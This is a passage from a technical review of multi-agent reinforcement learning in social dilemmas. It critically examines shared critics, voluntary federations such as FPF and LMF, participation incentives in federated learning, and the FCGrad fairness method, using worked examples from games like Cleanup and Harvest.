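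Guo and colleagues also trained independent PPO agents with and without a shared network, under both individual and common rewards. Sharing the network barely changed the learning curves, and individual rewards usually led to lower returns than common rewards whether or not the network was shared. If the shared network included the critic, as it commonly does in PPO programs, this is good evidence that sharing an own-view critic does not change selfish behaviour.

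The benchmark is less informative about centralised critics. MAPPO did well in Cleanup, where its agents trained on a shared reward, according to the settings Guo and colleagues published. They credit the result to MAPPO's access to information from all agents, but because of the shared reward, the right comparison is with independent PPO on a common reward. MAPPO had no consistent advantage over that method. Its training was less stable, and it did much worse in a version of Harvest where two agents must guard a room together and in a game where agents exchange gifts.

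Even this comparison does not isolate the critic's effect, because the training settings also differ. In Cleanup, MAPPO collected experience from 4 copies of the game at a time and independent PPO from 256. The program has an option to give MAPPO individual rewards, which would provide the missing case of selfish agents with a centralised critic.

Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPPO-LCR*, tested that case in a simpler game. They placed 40,000 agents on a grid, where each belongs to five overlapping groups of five. An agent either contributes 1 to every group it belongs to or contributes nothing. The game multiplies the contributions in each group by r and divides the result equally among its members. A contributor gets back only r/5 of each unit it pays in, so contributing changes its own payoff by

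5 · (r/5 − 1) = r − 5

and the total payoff of all agents by 5(r − 1). Whenever r lies between 1 and 5, contributing helps the population but costs the contributor. At r = 4, each agent earns 15 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does.

MAPPO with individual payoffs was run 50 times at each value of r. Every run below r = 5 ended with nobody contributing, and every run above it ended with everyone contributing. At exactly 5, where an agent's own payoff is the same whether or not it contributes, 42.5 per cent of agents contributed on average. Although the centralised critic evaluated the choices of the whole population, agents still switched to contributing at the point where it became in their own interest. The critic did make learning more reliable, with results varying less from run to run than under independent PPO.

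This critic had a single output for the whole grid rather than one per agent. If Yang and colleagues fitted it to individual returns, as their description suggests, it estimated the population's mean return and was effectively a blended joint-state critic. As in the earlier commons example, blending would still have had little influence, because the gain from withholding a contribution and the harm to others are both immediate, while the critic covers only future rewards.

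Some agents did contribute when r was below 5 if the researchers strengthened a term that encourages random exploration. Yang and colleagues argue that this gave the critic more examples of cooperation to learn from. Part of the effect may be that agents pushed to act more randomly contribute more often. When r was above 5, the same setting slowed the approach to full cooperation.

Yang and colleagues obtained cooperation at lower values of r by changing the reward. They gave each agent a bonus of 3/4 for every contributor in its central group, including itself. Contributing therefore added 0.75 to an agent's own reward, which should lower the point where contributing is worthwhile from r = 5 to r = 4.25. In the experiments, agents switched to contributing at about r = 4.4. The critic's design was unchanged, and the switching point moved almost as far as the change in the agents' own rewards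 would predict.

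## Voluntary federations in social dilemmas

In the studies of power companies, drivers and contributors on a grid, researchers decided which agents would share a network, a decision in which self-interested agents would want a say. In *Egoism, utilitarianism and egalitarianism in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), Dong, Li and colleagues designed a federation for agents with conflicting interests, but every agent had to take part. Much the same team made membership voluntary in *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (2025) and tested the new versions in several games, including the apple-collecting dilemmas Cleanup and Harvest.

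This work comes closest to testing whether sharing networks can restrain self-interested agents. The federations earned high total returns, and members earned more than outsiders. However, the papers mostly describe agents sharing policies rather than critics, two of the three methods also train on a team reward, and the researchers chose the members. The results are therefore weak evidence about shared critics and even weaker evidence about whether a selfish agent would join.

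### Own return, average return and equality

Dong and colleagues score behaviour in three ways, which they call egoism, utilitarianism and egalitarianism:

egoism of agent i = E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ,ₜ]

utilitarianism = E[Σₜ γᵗ r̄ₜ]

egalitarianism = −E[Σₜ γᵗ · (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ,ₜ − r̄ₜ)²]

Here rᵢ,ₜ is agent i's reward at step t and r̄ₜ is the average over all N agents. "Egoism" in these papers means an agent's own return, not selfish conduct. When Dong and colleagues report reduced egoism among agents outside the federation, they mean those agents earned less.

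In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the equality score is −6.25 when one agent exploits a cooperator, but 0 for both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so equality alone gives no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The score also doesn't account for turn-taking, because it compares rewards at each step. If a resource pays 1 per step to whichever of two agents holds it, the score is −0.25 per step whether the agents alternate or one keeps the resource throughout. They could improve the score only by leaving the resource idle.

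### How the federation pulls on its members

An agent that knows only its own rewards can't compute the average return or the equality score. In the Decentralized and Federated (D&F) framework, the 2024 method, a central controller therefore trains two additional policies. One, with parameters ω, aims for a high average return. The other, with parameters ω̄, aims for equality and gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. Each agent trains its own parameters θᵢ to maximise

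own return − (λᵤ/2)‖θᵢ − ω‖² − (λₑ/2)‖θᵢ − ω̄‖²

The last two terms are penalties that grow with the squared distance between the agent's parameters and the federation's. The weights λᵤ and λₑ set the strength of these penalties and were 1 and 0.1 in the main experiments with the voluntary version.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on these weights. Let each player's only parameter be its probability p of cooperating. Against a partner that cooperates with probability q, a player's expected payoff falls at a rate of 1 + q as p rises. Suppose the federation's policy always cooperates, and ignore the equality penalty. If both players maximise their penalised payoffs, they settle at

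p = (λᵤ − 1)/(λᵤ + 1)

With a weight of 1 they still always defect. With a weight of 3 they cooperate half the time, and with a weight of 9 they do so 80 per cent of the time. In the actual method the members also pull on the federation's policy, which lowers the middle figure from 50 to about 36 per cent. (These weights aren't comparable with the ones in the experiments, because the scale of rewards and parameters differs from game to game.)

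Each member keeps its own reward, but D&F also penalises it for differing from a policy trained on the team reward. D&F therefore changes the agents' objectives as well as what they share.

### One round of the voluntary version

Flexible-Participation Federation (FPF) keeps the same objectives but lets some agents stay out. According to the published algorithm, a round goes as follows:

1. The federation sends ω and ω̄ to every agent, including the outsiders.
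2. Each agent draws a batch from its own stored experience and adjusts its parameters until the gradient of its penalised objective is small.
3. Each member keeps its new parameters θᵢ and uploads a copy of ω that it has moved slightly towards them, ω − αλᵤ(ω − θᵢ), where α is the learning rate.
4. The federation averages the uploads and moves ω a fraction η of the way towards that average.
5. The federation trains ω on the average reward and ω̄ on the equality score, using pooled experience.

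Steps 3 and 4 together amount to

ω ← ω + ηαλᵤ(θ̄ − ω)

where θ̄ is the mean of the members' parameters. If η were 0.5, α 0.01 and λᵤ 1, ω would move half of one per cent of the way to the members' mean in each round. Unlike agents in ordinary federated averaging, the members never replace their parameters with the average.

Step 5 removes much of the privacy that usually motivates federated learning, because the federation needs the agents' experience and rewards. In the published algorithm, the pool even includes experience from agents that have opted out.

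### Local federations without a team reward

Local Multi-Federation (LMF), the other method in the 2025 paper, has no controller and neither of the two additional policies. Agents form groups and average their parameters with the other members, much as in gossip averaging, while each follows the gradient of its own return:

θᵢ ← Σⱼ cᵢⱼ θⱼ + α ∇(own return of agent i)

In a second variant, the agents exchange gradients instead of parameters. Dong and colleagues consider this more private and found that it works about as well.

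| Method | What the agent pursues | Reward used by the federation | Agents taking part in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| D&F | Own return, with a pull towards the federation | Average reward and equality | All |
| FPF | Own return, with a pull towards the federation | Average reward and equality | Half |
| LMF | Own return | None | All in the main tests |

LMF changes what agents share but not their rewards, so it is the most relevant of the three to the effect of sharing alone. However, there is little reason to expect it to make agents less selfish. Suppose A cooperates with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.4 in the prisoner's dilemma, and the learning rate is 0.1. A's payoff falls by 1.4 per unit increase in its own probability of cooperating, and B's by 1.8. If they learn separately, their probabilities drop to 0.66 and 0.22. If they average their parameters first, as in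 LMF, they drop to 0.46 and 0.42. Averaging makes the two players more alike, but the mean falls from 0.6 to 0.44 either way, because neither player's gradient includes the harm it does to the other.

### What the convergence theorems cover

Dong and colleagues prove one theorem about FPF and one about LMF. The FPF theorem bounds the squared gradient of the federation's objective by a term proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of steps, plus a constant that further training doesn't remove. A second part of the theorem similarly bounds the average squared distance between the agents' parameters and ω.

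The proof needs the pull to be strong compared with L, which measures how quickly the gradient of an agent's return can change as its parameters change:

λᵤ > 2√2 (λₑ + L)

With weights of 1 and 0.1, L must be below about 0.25, which the method does not guarantee for a neural network. The assumptions also treat each agent's return as a fixed function of its own parameters, but in a game that function changes whenever the other agents learn.

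A small gradient in the averaging step doesn't mean a high average return. The gradient that Dong and colleagues derive for this step depends only on the gap between the federation's parameters, ω, and the agents' parameters. If all the agents had the same parameters as the federation, the gradient would be zero even if they all defected.

The bound becomes tighter as more agents join, through the factor

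(N/Nₚ − 1)/(N − 1)

where Nₚ is the number of members. For ten agents, the factor is 1 with a single member, 0.11 with five and 0 with ten. Statisticians use the same factor for the error of an average taken over a random sample of Nₚ out of N. Its appearance suggests that the proof treats the members as a random sample, but agents that choose whether to join are unlikely to be one. If only the agents with the most to gain join, their average may differ systematically from that of the whole population, and the bound may not hold.

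The second theorem shows that LMF's members approach the same parameters if the averaging weights are balanced, the gradients are bounded, the learning rate shrinks, and the links connect all members to one another within some fixed number of steps. Sharing parameters doesn't ensure that the agents balance their own return, the average return and equality, although Dong and colleagues conclude that it does. Agents with identical parameters can all strip the same patch of apples, and they can earn very different amounts if some start closer to the apples than others.

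### Which networks the agents share

The 2025 paper almost always describes the shared parameters as policy parameters, though it once says that each agent samples data to optimise "the policy or value function". The learners in its comparisons vary from game to game. In the resource games, the selfish baseline is independent PPO. In Cleanup and Harvest, most of the baselines are independent deep Q-networks (IDQN), which are Q-learners without a separate actor, so averaging their networks averages critics and policies at once.

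The choice of baselines suggests that the federations in Cleanup and Harvest also consisted of Q-learners. If so, those experiments involved shared value functions, but they still wouldn't show what happens when agents share a critic and keep separate actors. The paper's main text doesn't describe that arrangement.

In the formal definitions, an agent's policy chooses one action from that agent's observation, while a federated policy chooses every agent's actions from the full state. But a distance between two sets of parameters only makes sense if the networks have the same shape, so the federated networks presumably also take one agent's observation as input. A value network with this input is an own-view critic, so any blending of interests in D&F and FPF would have to come from the team reward on which the federation trains ω.

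### Three resource games

The first experiments used Job Scheduling, Matthew Effect and Manufacturing Plant, three games in which agents compete for scarce resources. Independent PPO agents, each maximising its own reward, earned as much in total as FPF and more than every other method tested, including PPO agents trained on the average reward, MAPPO and three methods designed for fairness.

These totals can't show that the federation curbed selfishness, because there was no loss from selfishness to recover. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes a similar game, Externality Mushrooms, in which exchanging rewards slightly lowered the total return, and concludes that it is not a social dilemma in the required sense. In Job Scheduling, the reason may be that there is only one resource. If it gives the same reward to whoever holds it, one greedy agent collects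 as much in total as several that take turns.

It is unclear whether MAPPO did badly because of its centralised critic or because of a team reward. Dong and colleagues list it among the methods that aim for a high collective return, so it may have trained on a team reward. Independent PPO also did badly when it trained on the average reward, which supports the team reward as the cause.

Of the researchers' three methods, D&F earned the most, with LMF close behind. FPF earned less than LMF, but only half the agents took part in FPF, which may explain the difference. The small gap between D&F and LMF suggests that the team reward added little in these games, since LMF has no team reward.

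Averaging more widely didn't always help either. In Matthew Effect, Dong and colleagues found that two fixed, separate federations earned more than several overlapping ones. They suggest that overlapping membership makes it harder for all the agents to reach consensus. But two separate federations can't reach a common consensus at all, so agreement among all the agents can't explain their higher return.

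The researchers measured equality by dividing the standard deviation of the agents' rewards by the mean. Two agents that earn 10 each score 0, and two that earn 20 and nothing score 1. FPF and LMF had low ratios in Matthew Effect and Manufacturing Plant, close to those of D&F. In Job Scheduling, a fairness method called SOTO and agents trained on the average reward both produced more equal results than FPF and LMF. Dong and colleagues suspect that with only one resource, a federation can't penalise greedy agents effectively unless it changes their rewards. The federation's equality score may also contribute, because if only one agent at a time can use the resource, taking turns scores no higher under the formula as written than letting one agent keep it.

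### Cleanup and Harvest

The researchers then ran Cleanup and Harvest with three and with five agents. FPF and LMF had the highest total returns in all four cases, and their members' rewards were about as equal as under D&F. The graph of total returns compares them with five other methods:

- Q-learners trained on the average reward
- Q-learners with a penalty for inequality
- Q-learners with one of two fairness objectives, called MIN and RMF, neither of which learned an efficient policy
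- agents that receive a bonus for influencing one another's actions

All five change the agents' rewards or objectives, and LMF did better without doing so. Taken at face value, this is the strongest evidence so far that sharing networks can raise the total return in a social dilemma without sharing rewards.

The LMF result conflicts with other evidence. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, PPO agents with individual rewards and a shared network earned almost nothing in Cleanup. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, agents that had first learned selfish policies had to give up most of their own reward before they cooperated fully. The most they could keep was estimated at between 29 and 33 per cent in Commons Harvest and between 25 and 29 per cent in Clean Up, whereas LMF's agents kept all of theirs.

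Small groups may explain part of the difference. If three agents collect apples equally well, a cleaner would eat about a third of the apples its work makes possible. In the seven-player version that Guo and colleagues used, it would eat about a seventh. In a small group, cleaning may therefore increase the cleaner's own total reward, and an agent needs only enough experience to learn this. Averaging networks lets it learn from the experience of three or five agents.

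One way to test this would be to compare LMF with agents that learn independently from their own rewards. Dong and colleagues report that comparison for total returns only in an appendix. Even if LMF did better, faster learning could be the reason. Mohamed and colleagues guarded against a similar mistake in their study of agents that value others' positions. They included a control that rescaled each agent's own reward without using information about the others, to check that concern for others produced the gain. A comparable control for LMF would let each agent average its network with those of agents playing in separate copies of the game. Those partners would supply experience but couldn't be harmed by its behaviour. If the agents still did as well, the benefit would come from pooled experience.

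Dong and colleagues report that the ratio measuring equality in these games fluctuated strongly for selfish Q-learners and for those trained on the average reward. Because its denominator is the mean reward, the ratio becomes unstable when agents earn close to nothing, so part of the fluctuation may reflect low earnings rather than unfairness.

The last set of experiments used four small games in which the cooperating agents share the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest, and face an adversary that acts at random. LMF and D&F came close to the best results, and LMF beat D&F in a predator-prey game.

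### Why outsiders earned less

Dong and colleagues also compared members with outsiders in FPF. In all three resource games, the outsiders earned less on average. The researchers take this as a sign that the federation serves its members' interests, but it may not mean that a selfish agent has a reason to join.

But the agents didn't choose whether to be members. The researchers put half of them in the federation at the start, and membership never changed. An agent deciding whether to leave would compare its return with what it would earn as an outsider once the federation had one fewer member, not with what the current outsiders earn.

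The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose that in a group of four agents with two members, the members earn 10 each and the outsiders 8. If the members do well by crowding out the others, a smaller federation leaves more for outsiders, who might earn 11 when there is only one member. A member that leaves would then go from 10 to 11, even though members were earning more than outsiders before it left. In general, a federation with k members is stable if

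in(k) ≥ out(k − 1) and out(k) ≥ in(k + 1)

where in(k) and out(k) are the returns of a member and an outsider when there are k members. Dong and colleagues measured in(k) and out(k) for a single value of k. To test the incentive, researchers would have to train populations with every possible number of members.

It is also surprising that the outsiders did worse if the federation works by restraining its members, because agents that hold back in a social dilemma leave more for those that don't. The result suggests that members became more capable rather than less selfish. In Job Scheduling, where all agents compete for one resource, the members may have gained only what the outsiders lost. The published comparison covers only the resource games, not Cleanup or Harvest, where exploitation of restrained members would be the main worry.

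The gap between members and outsiders may have an even simpler cause. The published algorithm saves an agent's new parameters only if it is a member. If followed literally, outsiders would start each round from their original parameters and hardly learn. The program used in the experiments may well differ from the published algorithm. The algorithm also trains every agent with the pull towards the federation, although the text says that only members train this way. Until someone resolves these points, the gap can't count as evidence of an incentive.

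Dong and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They leave to future work how to let agents join and quit freely during training, and how to reliably measure the risk that others exploit the members.

### Who joins and who trains alone

Researchers have studied the decision to join more thoroughly for ordinary federated learning, where participants train a model to make predictions and don't act in a common environment. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, model m agents with n data points each. The agents' data have different averages, μ₁ to μₘ, spaced evenly at a distance Δ. An agent that trains alone has a cost of a/n, where a is a constant that depends on the task. An agent that joins a federation of k members has a cost of

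a/(kn) + |μᵢ − μ̄|

where μ̄ is the average over the members. The first term falls as the federation gains data. The second is the price of using a model fitted to other agents' data.

The members at the two ends of the group have the most reason to leave. They are (k − 1)Δ/2 away from the average, so they stay only if

a/(kn) + (k − 1)Δ/2 ≤ a/n

which for more than one member simplifies to k ≤ 2a/(nΔ). By a similar calculation, the nearest outsider stays out if k + 1 is at least 2a/(nΔ). A federation is therefore in equilibrium when its members are neighbours in the ordering and it has grown about as large as 2a/(nΔ) allows.

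For example, with 20 agents, a = 790, n = 100 and Δ = 1, an agent training alone has a loss of 7.9. The limit on federation size is 15.8, so 15 agents join. The middle member's loss is only about 0.5, while those at the ends have a loss of 7.5 and barely benefit. The next agent would have a loss of 8.0 if it joined, so it stays out. If every agent had twice as much data, only seven would join, because training alone would give a lower loss.

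Nobody joining is also always an equilibrium. An agent that joins an empty federation has only its own data to learn from, so it still incurs 7.9.

Yi and colleagues also prove that the equilibria in which some agents join are the best outcomes for the group, if the equilibrium number of members is unique and odd. In the example, the agents' total cost is 158 if everyone trains alone, 107.9 if all 20 join and 103.4 if 15 join, so compulsory membership would be slightly worse than voluntary.

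The same model can run over many rounds. After each round, a server announces the number of members and the average of their data, and every agent switches if it would have done better with the other choice. Yi and colleagues prove that membership comes within one agent of an equilibrium in finite time. It may not settle completely, because the two agents at the ends can keep leaving and rejoining together. If nobody belongs at the start, nobody ever joins. The FPF experiments avoided this problem by starting with half the agents as members.

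Private and common interest agree in the model partly because of what it leaves out. Yi and colleagues doubt that the agreement would hold in more complex settings, and name the even spacing as one assumption that may matter. Other work on federated learning treats a gap between private and common interest as normal. *Model-sharing Games* (2020) looks for groups that no participants want to leave, and *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021) bounds how much worse such groups can be than the best possible grouping. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) considers participants that can settle into several equilibria, and steers them towards the best one for the group by adding a small, gradually shrinking adjustment to their choices.

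For agents in a social dilemma, the model's most important omission is the effect of members' behaviour on an outsider's cost. In Cleanup, an agent that stays out of the federation still eats the apples that grow when members clean the river. Joining may also change how an agent behaves, and the restraint it learns may lose it more reward than better estimates gain. The model includes neither effect, so its favourable result doesn't carry over to social dilemmas.

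### Free-riding on a federation

An agent can free-ride on other agents' learning as well as on their restraint. *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (2026) describes participants that skip their own training but use the models that others have trained. FPF allows this because the federation sends its parameters to everyone. An outsider could start from the federation's policy and train it further for its own benefit without uploading anything. The outsiders in the experiments could not choose this strategy.

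*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) attributes free-riding to schemes that reward all participants directly for the accuracy of the common model, and proposes a scoring rule that ties each participant's payment to its contribution. Even under this rule, nobody takes part if contributing costs too much. A similar scheme for a shared critic would have to reward agents for useful experience. This would address free-riding but not selfish behaviour in the environment, since an agent could supply excellent data about Harvest while stripping every patch it came to.

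*Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) considers competing companies that form groups under two rules. A company may benefit from others only if at least one other company benefits from it, and no company may help a competitor, even indirectly through a third party. A trusted coordinator, which knows which companies compete and whose data would help whom, sorts the companies into groups and merges groups when this brings a gain without breaking either rule.

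These rules suit companies that want better predictions without changing how they compete. In a social dilemma such as Harvest, where all the agents compete for the same apples, the rules would leave each agent without federation partners. But a joint-state critic would have to include rivals' losses to restrain anyone.

A federation that forms may not last. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) models participants that decide in each round whether to take part and what to report. The model has tipping points at which a small change in the rules, such as a slightly weaker sanction, sets off a chain of departures. This cannot happen in FPF because its membership is fixed. If agents could leave, each departure would take away experience and, in a game like Cleanup, possibly a cleaner, which would give the remaining members less reason to stay.

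## Separate critics for individual and collective return

An averaged critic combines every agent's interests in one estimate, so an agent that learns from it can't tell whether its new behaviour raises or lowers its own return. Federations that pull agents' parameters together have a similar weakness. An alternative is to give each agent two critics, one for its own return and one for the group's average return, and to decide at every update how much weight each should get. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) does this with a method called FCGrad. In tests, its agents earned more equal returns than agents trained on the group's return alone. The agents don't share critics, though. Each trains its own two, and it can train the collective one only because the agents share their rewards.

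### Who loses under a collective objective

A team reward removes an agent's incentive to exploit the others, but it can train an agent to clean the river even when doing so lowers its individual return, as in the earlier two-agent version of Cleanup.

Kim and Sycara observed this in a version of Cleanup with four agents, two of which always started near the polluted river and two near the apples. When all four trained on the average return, one of the agents that started near the apples monopolised them, while one that started near the river mostly cleaned. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) reports a similar split among agents that gave heavy weight to the whole group's reward. Two of them each picked more than 700 apples, and the average reward was 230.3. When each agent put a weight of 0.2 on its own reward, four agents picked apples, two kept cleaning, and the average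 reward rose by about a third, to 305.5.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, found an even larger gap with seven agents that each had their own critic. When the agents were trained on their total return, only two learned to harvest, and the group ate about 40 apples per episode. When they were trained on the sum of the logarithms of their returns, all seven ate similar amounts, and the group ate about 120. The logarithm makes the actor's update divide each agent's advantage by that agent's expected return, so a gain of 1 counts five times as much for an agent that expects 2 as for one that expects 10.

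The first group did badly even on the total it was trained to maximise, so poor learning must be part of the explanation. Xu and colleagues blame the weak link between an agent's actions and its team reward, as Peng and colleagues did for their drivers. Training also lasted only 300,000 steps.

Taking logarithms of the payoffs also lowers the weight an agent must give to others' payoffs before it will cooperate. Adding 1 to the earlier payoffs, because zero has no logarithm, gives a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1. An agent that adds a fraction of its partner's payoff to its own will cooperate with a cooperator if the fraction is at least 2/3. If it uses the logarithms of the payoffs instead, the threshold falls to log(6/4)/log(4/1), or about 0.29, because logarithms give more weight to the exploited partner's low payoff. In Cleanup, agents did best with a weight of 0.7 on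 the others' returns and worst with a weight of 1, which again favours keeping some self-interest.

### The self-oriented and team-oriented networks

Researchers had combined individual and collective learning before FCGrad. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* (2020), all cooperating agents share a global critic, and each also has a local critic for its own reward. Both critics guide the same policy.

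*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) separates the policies as well. In its method, SOTO, each actor has a self-oriented subnetwork, which maximises the agent's own return, and a team-oriented one, which maximises a measure of social welfare. The team-oriented subnetwork receives the agent's observation, its neighbours' estimated returns and the self-oriented subnetwork's action probabilities. The critic also has two parts, one for each subnetwork.

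Both critics, including the team-oriented one, predict the agent's own return rather than the group's, each under the policy it belongs to. The team-oriented policies take the group into account through the advantages that agents send one another. One of the welfare measures gives the poorest agent's advantage a weight of 1/2, the next poorest agent's a weight of 1/4, and so on. Suppose three agents have returns of 2, 4 and 10, and their latest advantages are −1, −1 and +4. The plain sum of the advantages is +2, but the weighted sum is −0.5 − 0.25 + 0.5 = −0.25, so the team-oriented policies become less likely to repeat those actions.

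Zimmer and colleagues kept the subnetworks separate because the other agents' advantages can mislead an agent. If it does something well while its neighbours do badly, the combined signal may be negative, and the agent may unlearn a useful skill because it can't tell who caused the bad result. The self-oriented subnetwork never receives the others' advantages, so they can't disturb what it has learned. The researchers also reasoned that an agent must know how to earn reward before it can be fair. Each agent therefore starts with its self-oriented policy, switches to the team-oriented policy increasingly often, and uses only the team-oriented policy in the second half of training.

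In Matthew Effect, where agents that collect more resources become better at collecting, SOTO earned more in total and distributed the earnings more equally than the same method without the self-oriented subnetwork. Replacing that subnetwork with a random, untrained one made the results worse, so the team-oriented policy was using what the self-oriented one had learned. SOTO also had the lowest waiting times in a simulation of nine traffic lights.

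This is good evidence that learning individual skills separately helps, but not that it curbs selfishness. Zimmer and colleagues note that when each agent in Matthew Effect maximises its own return, together they also come close to maximising the total. Each critic also ignores how one agent's actions affect the others, which is the source of conflict in a social dilemma. Their convergence theorem therefore leaves an error that depends on the size of those effects.

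### How FCGrad combines two gradients

FCGrad has one policy per agent. Let V_ind be the agent's expected return and V_col the average expected return of all N agents. The two critics supply two policy gradients, g_ind and g_col, which are the directions in which the agent's parameters should move to raise V_ind and V_col fastest. At each update, the agent does the following:

1. It computes the inner product g_ind · g_col. A negative result means that the gradients conflict, so a small step along either one lowers the other return.
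2. If they don't conflict, it moves along the weighted sum (1 − β)g_ind + βg_col, where β is a fixed weight.
3. If they conflict and V_ind is no higher than V_col, it follows its own gradient after removing the part that would lower the group's return: g_ind − (g_ind · g_col / ‖g_col‖²) g_col.
4. If they conflict and V_ind is higher than V_col, it follows the group's gradient after removing the part that would lower its own return: g_col − (g_ind · g_col / ‖g_ind‖²) g_ind.

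For example, suppose that one of four agents in Cleanup has two parameters. The first controls how much it cleans. Each unit of cleaning costs the agent 3 and brings the others 7 in total, which raises the average by 1. The second controls how eagerly it takes apples that others would have eaten. Each unit earns it 1 and costs the others 1, so the average stays the same. The gradients are

g_ind = (−3, 1) and g_col = (1, 0)

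Their inner product is −3, so they conflict. If the agent earns less than average, its adjusted gradient is (−3, 1) + 3 · (1, 0) = (0, 1). It then takes more apples and cleans as much as before. If it earns more than average, its adjusted gradient is (1, 0) + 0.3 · (−3, 1) = (0.1, 0.3). It then cleans a little more and takes just enough extra apples to make up for the reward it loses by cleaning. The table compares the effects of a step of size 0.1 along each adjusted gradient with those of a step along a plain weighted sum.

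| Update | Direction | Own return | Average return | Others' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, β = 0.5 | (−1, 0.5) | +0.35 | −0.10 | −0.75 |
| FCGrad, agent below average | (0, 1) | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| FCGrad, agent above average | (0.1, 0.3) | 0 | +0.01 | +0.04 |

The second row follows from the definition of the average. If one agent's return rises and the average stays the same, the others together lose exactly what it gains. In a conflict, FCGrad therefore lets agents that earn less than average take return from the others, and makes agents that earn more than average help the others as far as possible, but no agent makes an update that is expected to lower its own return.

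### What the fairness guarantee assumes

Kim and Sycara prove two theorems. The first is that a small enough FCGrad step lowers neither V_ind nor V_col, provided that both change smoothly with the agent's parameters. They also claim that every agent's return improves if all agents use FCGrad, but this doesn't follow. Each agent's update avoids lowering its own return and the average return, but it can lower another agent's return, as the second row of the table shows.

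The second theorem states that the gap between V_ind and V_col shrinks to zero, so all agents end up with equal returns. It requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate and never exceed a limit proportional to the gap. It also assumes conflict recurrence: as long as a gap remains, the gradients will conflict again later. This assumption is necessary because only the conflict rule favours whichever return is lower. Kim and Sycara consider it reasonable in mixed-motive games, but acknowledge that it may fail in practice and that the choice of β can affect whether it holds.

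Removing the conflicting part of the gradient doesn't always curb selfish behaviour, even when individual and collective return conflict at every step. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let a player cooperate with probability p and its partner with probability q. Raising p changes the player's own payoff at a rate of −(1 + q) and the average payoff at a rate of 1.5 − q. The first rate is always negative and the second always positive, so the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and removing the conflicting part leaves no update. If A cooperates with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, A earns 3.84 per round and B earns 0.84, and neither player's probability ever changes. A larger network wouldn't help, because all its parameters affect the payoffs only through p.

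The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that an adjusted gradient keeps at least half the length of the shorter original, which can fail when the gradients are more than 150 degrees apart. FCGrad can make up for a sacrifice only by adjusting some other behaviour, such as taking apples in the example above. Games with many situations usually have one. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, an averaged joint-state critic leads both players to cooperate, while FCGrad leaves their initial policies unchanged. A weighted sum of the two gradients would also lead them to cooperate if β were above 0.8, because each player would then effectively keep less than 3/5 of its own reward, the limit Willis and colleagues found for reward sharing.

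Equal returns can also be equally poor, the same weakness as in Dong and colleagues' equality score.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), much the same team that studied logarithmic returns, criticise FCGrad in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* for lacking an equilibrium analysis. In their alternative, agents update one after another, and each update raises a common measure of fair welfare. They prove that the policies approach Nash equilibria, but only in the sense that no agent can raise the common measure by changing its policy alone. A self-interested agent might still raise its own return by defecting. The proof also requires positive rewards, which rules out games with penalties, such as Coins.

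### Results in three unequal games

Kim and Sycara tested FCGrad in modified versions of three games from *SocialJax*. Unfair Coins has the same rewards and penalties as Coins, but 15 out of every 16 coins are green and one is red. Cleanup and Harvest each had four agents with fixed starting positions, two of them near the apples. All methods used independent PPO, with four training runs each:

- **Col** trains every agent on the average return.
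- **Ind** trains every agent on its own return.
- **IA**, inequity aversion, lowers an agent's reward when it earns more or less than the others.
- **Weighted** always uses the weighted sum of the two gradients and ignores conflicts.
- **PCGrad** adjusts both gradients when they conflict and averages them, without checking who earns less.
- **AgA** adjusts the gradients according to whether the collective return is near a stable point.

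The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if all agents earn the same. If one agent earns everything, it is 0.5 with two agents and 0.75 with four.

| Method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Col | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Ind | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| IA | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
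| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

FCGrad distributed returns most equally in Unfair Coins and Cleanup. In Harvest, inequity aversion was slightly more equal, but its agents earned little. In Cleanup, FCGrad's average return was comparable to that of Col, which trains for that average, and FCGrad's worst-off agent earned more than the worst-off agent under any other method. In Harvest, FCGrad had the highest average and minimum returns. The paper presents returns as training curves without stating final totals.

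The agents that lost out under Col differed from game to game. In Cleanup, the agent that mostly cleaned was exploited, since others ate the apples its work made possible. In Harvest, the two agents that started far from the apples earned less than the two that started nearby. In Unfair Coins, the red player earned little mainly because few of the coins were its own. The Gini coefficient of 0.474 means that the green player earned about 97 per cent of the total, not much more than the 94 per cent it would have earned if each player took only its own coins. When the players trained on their own returns, the green player did worse, probably because the red player kept taking its coins. With two agents, the Gini coefficient can exceed 0.5 only if one of them has a negative return.

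Combining the two returns in a weighted sum, with no rule for handling conflicts, produced most of the reduction in inequality. It accounted for 87 per cent of the drop from Col to FCGrad in Cleanup and 92 per cent in Unfair Coins. Harvest was the only environment where the conflict rule accounted for more than half.

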